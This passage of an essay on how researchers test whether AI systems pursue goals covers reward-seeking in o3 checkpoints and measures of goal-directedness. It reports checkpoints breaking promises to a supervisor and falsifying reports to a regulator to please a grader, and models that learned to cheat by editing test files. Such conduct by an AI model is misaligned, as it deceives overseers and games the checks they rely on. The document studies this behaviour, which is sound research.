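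On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against users, leadership or the law. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have changed more too. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises, and the researchers don't know why the two differ.

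Another test involved a choice that matters more than quotation marks. The model can finish a program only by using a certain editing tool, but to get the necessary permissions, it must first promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

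| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded. A model that cared only about its developers' wishes would have done the opposite, and one that cared only about finishing tasks would have broken its promise under both beliefs. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the tests would fail unless it finished the program. It then made the promise and broke it.

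The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore hardly changed its behaviour, whereas learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. We would expect this if the model already assumed that the grader rewarded completion. A second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

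### Checking the measure

Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models where they had a good idea which authority the model followed, since nobody knows this in advance for o3. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. For example, in the contest between grader and users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions.

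The method worked less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the training, because the original model had leaned towards the grader even more. That is plausible, but it also shows that the size of a single gap is harder to interpret than a change in the gap.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table shows the average gap on comprehensions over the grader's three opponents.

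| Model | Before training that rewarded cheating | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had already judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi, an open-weight Chinese model, and the gaps are consistent with that. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one trick. Højmark and colleagues treat the result both as support for their measure and as evidence that learning to cheat increases reward-seeking. It can't fully be both, because using it to validate the measure requires assuming that models that cheat are more reward-seeking.

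The study's evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The released o3 had safety training, so the results may not apply to it. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in ways unrelated to the documents' claims. In some tasks the models rarely recalled what they had learned, so a small gap could mean either that a model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents had little effect on it.

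Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between the sets of documents, such as one being more believable, can't explain a change from one checkpoint to the next. This argument fails if later checkpoints are more sensitive to such a difference. They examined several explanations of this kind and found none that accounted for the results.

Research on other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. This evidence is weaker, because a model can be aware of its grader without trying to please it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current AI systems as somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of systems that want to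 perform well in training and tests.

### Turner's claim and the two alignment problems

Turner predicted that RL would not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal. The o3 results don't meet the conditions of his published test. Breaking the promise both earned approval and completed the task, so the model didn't have to choose between them. The model also didn't tamper with the grader. The odd-number request sets the task against the reward, but Turner requires a model to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across a wide range of tasks. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints acted to please the grader in 39–42% of transcripts.

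The results count against a comforting idea that people might take from Turner's work, that a model trained with RL won't use the concept of reward. But they fit his account of training, because an update can strengthen a network's reliance on beliefs about the grader whenever those beliefs help it get a reward.

Under the distinction between inner and outer alignment, the agent that ran past the coin was a clear inner failure, because the reward was right and the agent learned something else. Oddly, a model that seeks reward is close to perfect inner alignment, since it pursues almost exactly what training measured, yet its developers still don't get what they want. It follows the grader even when the grader is wrong, and nobody knows what it will do without one.

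The remedy for the coin agent may not work for a reward-seeking model either. Moving the coin means that running right no longer reliably reaches it, so the reward favours seeking the coin. But a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will get full marks on any new example the developers add. Training it on honesty could teach it only that graders reward honesty in situations of that kind.

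### Telling the motives apart

The study doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that uses approval to get something else. As long as a grader is present, both do what they think it rewards. A model could also seek different kinds of reward. Redwood Research distinguishes agents that seek reward for a whole task, agents that seek whatever reinforces their current action, and agents that want to keep their influence over the model's behaviour. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task, which reinforces every action in it equally. Seeking reward for the task then leads to the same behaviour as seeking reinforcement for each action, so training can't separate the two goals, just as it couldn't separate getting the coin from reaching the end of the level.

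Redwood suggests *honest tests*, in which developers would give a model real control over its own reward inside a sealed-off system and truthfully tell it that misusing this control might stop them from releasing it. A model that wants only reward for the current task should take the reward anyway, while one that wants to be released, either for its own sake or for some distant goal, should refuse. But a model with the intended motive would refuse too, so a refusal would do little to show whether the model has that motive. The model might also not believe the offer, and training away the bad responses could just teach it to be suspicious.

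Contrastive documents might avoid some of this suspicion. Researchers could train two copies of a model to believe that the grader rewards breaking a promise and that the developers want honesty. One copy would also learn that scores determine which version the developers keep. The other would learn that the developers have already chosen, though the grader still scores every answer. A model that values approval for its own sake should break the promise equally often either way, while one that seeks approval to stay in service should break it less often once the developers have chosen.

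A large difference between the copies would be good evidence that approval was a means to something else. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because a cautious model with a distant goal might keep pleasing the grader in case the documents were wrong. Pleasing graders might also have become a habit, whatever the original reason.

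## How researchers test whether a system pursues a goal

A model that pleases graders out of habit can behave just like one that has their approval as its goal. To tell them apart, researchers need to decide what counts as having a goal. On one account, a system has whatever goals best predict its behaviour. On another, a goal is a mechanism inside the system, and behaviour is only evidence of it.

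### The intentional stance

The best-known defender of the first account is Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whose test for goals Sutton borrowed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do:

- From the *physical stance*, you work out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.
- From the *design stance*, you assume it will do what its designer intended. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
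- From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

The intentional stance works well for a chess program, which won't take your knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail really has beliefs and desires.

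Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. It is often the only practical method for predicting people. An obvious objection is that it also works for a lectern, which stays exactly where a rational agent would stay if it wanted above all to be there. Dennett answers that the stance gives us no new predictions about the lectern, because we already knew it wouldn't move.

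Dennett wrote in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that something is an intentional system only in relation to a person trying to predict it. By 1981 he was explicitly rejecting the apparent implication that goals are a matter of opinion. How well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we can choose whether to adopt it.

The method also limits what a system can be like inside. A thermostat's mechanism could also control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say the thermostat wants a warm room. If it could also notice people shivering, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the windows for draughts, it would need far more complicated machinery, and very few other goals would fit its behaviour.

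Language models are harder to interpret than animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's drives, such as hunger, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are unsure of both the drives and the beliefs, so if it gives a false answer, it may be mistaken or trying to mislead.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their answers. They used 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social-science experiments. Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each case, giving a probability for some and a decision for others, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds. If a model has a belief about the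 case, a single number should predict all its answers.

Predictions based on one number ranked answers correctly about 80–95% of the time for the most capable models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but were much less accurate for weaker models. This supports attributing beliefs to capable models, at least in decisions of this kind. It doesn't show that they have goals of their own, because 12 of the 16 prompts specified the payoffs or the rule to follow.

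### Goals as internal mechanisms

Dennett compares the opposing account to how we think about viruses. Whether you have a virus is a fact about your body, and an observer can only guess at it from your symptoms. Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that attempts to interpret minds from behaviour alone have gradually fallen out of favour. He wants researchers to work out an AI system's beliefs and goals from its internal computation as well as its behaviour.

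Finding out what a system represents is not enough to show that it pursues a goal, because a system that believes a war has started and a system that wants to start one may both represent the same war. Chalmers proposes building a "thought logger" that would list a system's goals and judgements as they change, but says there are no broad and reliable techniques for this yet.

One partial test uses a *probe*, a small classifier like those Ma and Rui trained to identify a coming rhyme from a model's activity. They found that a network may not use the information a probe detects, so researchers also change the activity to see whether behaviour changes. For example, when the representation of a black piece was changed to a white one in a network trained on the board game Othello, the network made moves that suited a white piece. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*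 also proposes interventions, to distinguish a system that only appears to have a goal from one with a mechanism that stores it.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that a system could form internal states that play the role of beliefs as a by-product of minimising a loss, much as it could form a mesa-objective.

### Measuring how far a model uses its abilities

If a model performs badly, it may lack the ability to do the task or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

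$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{S-S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{random}}},$$

where $S$ is the model's average score on a task, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from random actions and $S_{\text{full}}$ is the best average score possible with the model's relevant abilities.

Suppose random play scores 20, full use of the model's measured abilities would score 100, and the model scores 60. Its goal-directedness is $(60-20)/(100-20)=0.5$. A weaker model whose abilities could earn at most 60 would get 1 for the same score. (Error-incoherence, by contrast, measures how much of a model's error varies between attempts.)

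In the experiments, models stacked imaginary blocks by writing commands. They had four tasks:

- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks.
- Divide blocks of known heights into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Build two such towers, even though 20% of actions go wrong and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
- Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

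Measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but a model could measure each block repeatedly. If one block is 10 cm tall and another is 9.5 cm, a model that measures each once will rank them wrongly about 36% of the time. Averaging 16 measurements of each reduces that to 7%.

Everitt and colleagues also tested each skill separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed every step as well as it had in those tests.

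Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on the two tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that their shortfall could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

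The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly general. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but left them out because those models often invented the environment's replies.

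The method assumes that models try harder on short, separate tests than on long tasks. If a model also makes little effort on the separate tests, it will appear less able and more goal-directed than it is. In the worked example, estimating its best possible score at 70 instead of 100 would raise its measured goal-directedness from 0.5 to 0.8. A low score could also result from a competing goal. For example, developers may have trained the model to finish quickly. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that builds excellent towers in order to get its developers to release it would get full marks.

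### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, move across a grid one square at a time towards a goal. The model could see the whole grid as text, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like, and a program could work out the best moves.

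All the model's moves were optimal on open grids, compared with 67% in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against the model relying on a simple habit such as always heading right, which the agent in CoinRun seems to have learned.

Other grids contained a key. The model succeeded every time when it needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys are useful in games. If so, pretraining had given it a tendency that competed with the goal in its prompt.

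Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activity before it began to reason. The probes were right about 70% of the time. Their predicted positions for the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. On those grids, however, they found the exact square no more than 40% of the time.

A move that is wrong on the real grid might make sense if the model has an inaccurate internal map. Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been optimal on the grid the probes decoded. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid, so some mistakes would be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also accounted for more of the model's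 moves (87%) than the decoded grid did (83%).

Researchers also looked for plans by using another probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The probe predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time from the model's activity after reasoning, and 42% of the time from its activity before reasoning. At best, it predicted the first five moves all correctly 7% of the time, using activity from before reasoning. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but that is a low baseline because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction for several steps.

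These results don't show that the decoded map guides the model's moves. When the researchers inserted activity from a grid with the agent or goal in a different place, the model's choices changed only if they inserted it at every layer, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Replacing every layer's activity at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Finding the goal's position in the activity is also ambiguous evidence, for the reason Chalmers gives. A model that only had to predict someone else's route would also need to represent the destination.

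### Looking for far-sighted behaviour

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for signs of goal-directedness without specifying a goal in advance. They compare how likely a policy is to come from a set of near-optimal policies for *sparse* rewards with how likely it is to come from a less goal-directed set, such as random policies. They use sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most situations, because an agent usually has to plan several steps ahead to earn them.

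If a classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of belonging to the first set, and the two sets were equally likely beforehand, the policy's goal-directedness score is $0.8/0.2=4$. In small artificial environments, policies with high scores tended to preserve future options and avoid getting stuck in one state.

The extension to language models is less convincing. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, applying the loss to every token, ten random tokens or one random token in each text. A classifier could predict roughly how sparse the loss had been from the models' activity, even on a second dataset. But predicting one random token doesn't require planning towards a distant result, so the classifier may have detected a difference in training unrelated to goals.

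### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that all such measures depend on how the researcher chooses to describe the system. For example, a tennis player who wins a match may have wanted to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win in under an hour. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat.

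A test can distinguish any two of these goals if they favour different actions. Suppose a tennis player can play safely, which wins 95% of matches but only 20% by a wide margin, or attack, which wins 85% of matches and 60% by a wide margin. A player who only wants to win should play safely, while one who wants a wide margin should attack. But the researcher would need another test to find out whether the player also cares about finishing quickly, and there is always another such detail to test. Designers who add blue doors to the maze with red doors have the same problem. In practice, they only need to rule out goals that would change behaviour in ways that matter.

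Some situations can't show whether a system pursues a goal. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random gets as much cheese as one that uses all its abilities. Everitt's formula is undefined in this case because the two scores are equal, which makes the denominator zero. With two competing mice, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

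Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical of looking for goals inside a network, because different networks could implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned, but their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted data points and didn't choose actions to achieve anything. The classifiers also used raw weights, whereas the probes of GPT-OSS used its activity.

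Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model of an agent fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Dennett could agree that it describes fit and still hold that goal-directedness is an objective property, because how well the model predicts behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest studying how agents behave together in realistic simulations, but they accept that existing measures can be useful where the measures' assumptions hold.

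### What behaviour cannot reveal

A description that fits all of an agent's past behaviour may still fail in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that favour the observer. The observer knows the agent's goal, and the agent has learned the true effects of its actions in its training environment and always chooses the action it expects to serve that goal best.

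In one example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system should choose B. Patients then start taking another drug that gives all of them the same blood pressure, which only 40% had before. Two models of how the treatments work fit all the training data, but they predict different results for patients taking the new drug.

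| | A works | B works | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the new drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the new drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer who had watched every earlier decision wouldn't know which of these models the system had learned, and so couldn't predict its choice.

Bellot and colleagues derive exact conditions for when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, let $z$ be the blood pressure that the new drug produces. The observer can be sure that the system won't choose A if

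$$P_B(z,\text{works})+P_A(z,\text{fails})>1,$$

where each term is a share of all the patients in training. The sum here is only $0.4+0.2=0.6$. The data show what the treatments do for the 40% of patients who already had that blood pressure, but not what they would do for the other 60% once the drug changes it. In the worst case for B, A would work for all of that 60% and B for none. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure and the two terms were 0.7 and 0.5, the sum would be 1.2 and the observer could rule out A.

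Observing an agent in more environments can narrow the possibilities. But its past behaviour rules out nothing if the agent learns that something has changed without learning how. The same is true if it pursues an unknown goal with no known connection to the one its designers measure, which is the case that worries people about inner alignment. A partial connection helps. Suppose the system has its own idea of health, which is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the designers' measure shows a good result. In the worst case, it could expect B to do 64 percentage points worse than A, compared with 40 when its goal is known.

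This is a problem for anyone using the intentional stance to assess AI risk. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion of Dennett's view, includes the objection that arguments about risk need other evidence, such as how a system works inside or what its training favours. One reply is that a good description of a system's goals should also predict what it does in new situations. But such a description requires assumptions about how the system works inside, so behaviour alone still isn't enough.

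### Which tests could separate the five views

All five views are compatible with a trained model pursuing a goal that someone puts in its prompt, so researchers can't choose between them by finding a high score on Everitt's measure or by decoding a goal's position from the model's activity. To tell the views apart, they would have to vary the training, the character or the consequences of the model's answer.

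Researchers could test Sutton's view most easily by applying Everitt's measure to the same model before and after RL. If pretraining provides structure without direction, the base model should make poor use of its abilities. A base model might not recognise an instruction as a task, so researchers would have to write the prompt as a document in which someone is already stacking blocks. A high score before RL would count against Sutton's view, but it wouldn't show whether the goal belonged to the network or to a character it was portraying.

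To test whether a goal belongs to more than one character the network plays, researchers could keep the weights fixed and change the character. If the network pursued the same outcome whichever character it played, as Claude partly did in the coin-flip experiment, the goal would be more than a feature of one character. Smolin and Wilder used a related design for beliefs. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then collected several probability estimates after each piece. About half the variation in the estimates came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so the models' beliefs depended partly on the text of the particular conversation. Researchers could use the same design to study goals by collecting choices between outcomes instead of probability estimates.

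Testing Bengio's view against Yudkowsky and Soares's requires a system trained only to predict. Researchers could ask it the earlier question of whether a seller will lie about a roof, and vary the consequences of a high or low answer. An honest predictor would give the same answer each time. If the answers consistently shifted in whichever direction brought about one particular outcome, that would be good evidence of a goal. If they never shifted, that would give Bengio's view some support, though the results of Bellot and colleagues suggest that the finding might not hold in situations unlike the test.

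Turner's view is about how training produces goals, so testing a single trained network can't settle it. Researchers would need to train many networks to the same loss, varying the starting weights or the order of examples, then test them in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions. To test for one possible goal, reward itself, they could compare the networks' grader gaps. Large differences between networks with equal losses would support Turner's claim that the loss doesn't determine the goal. If nearly all the networks pursued the same goal, the loss and data would be a better guide to a network's goals than he thinks.
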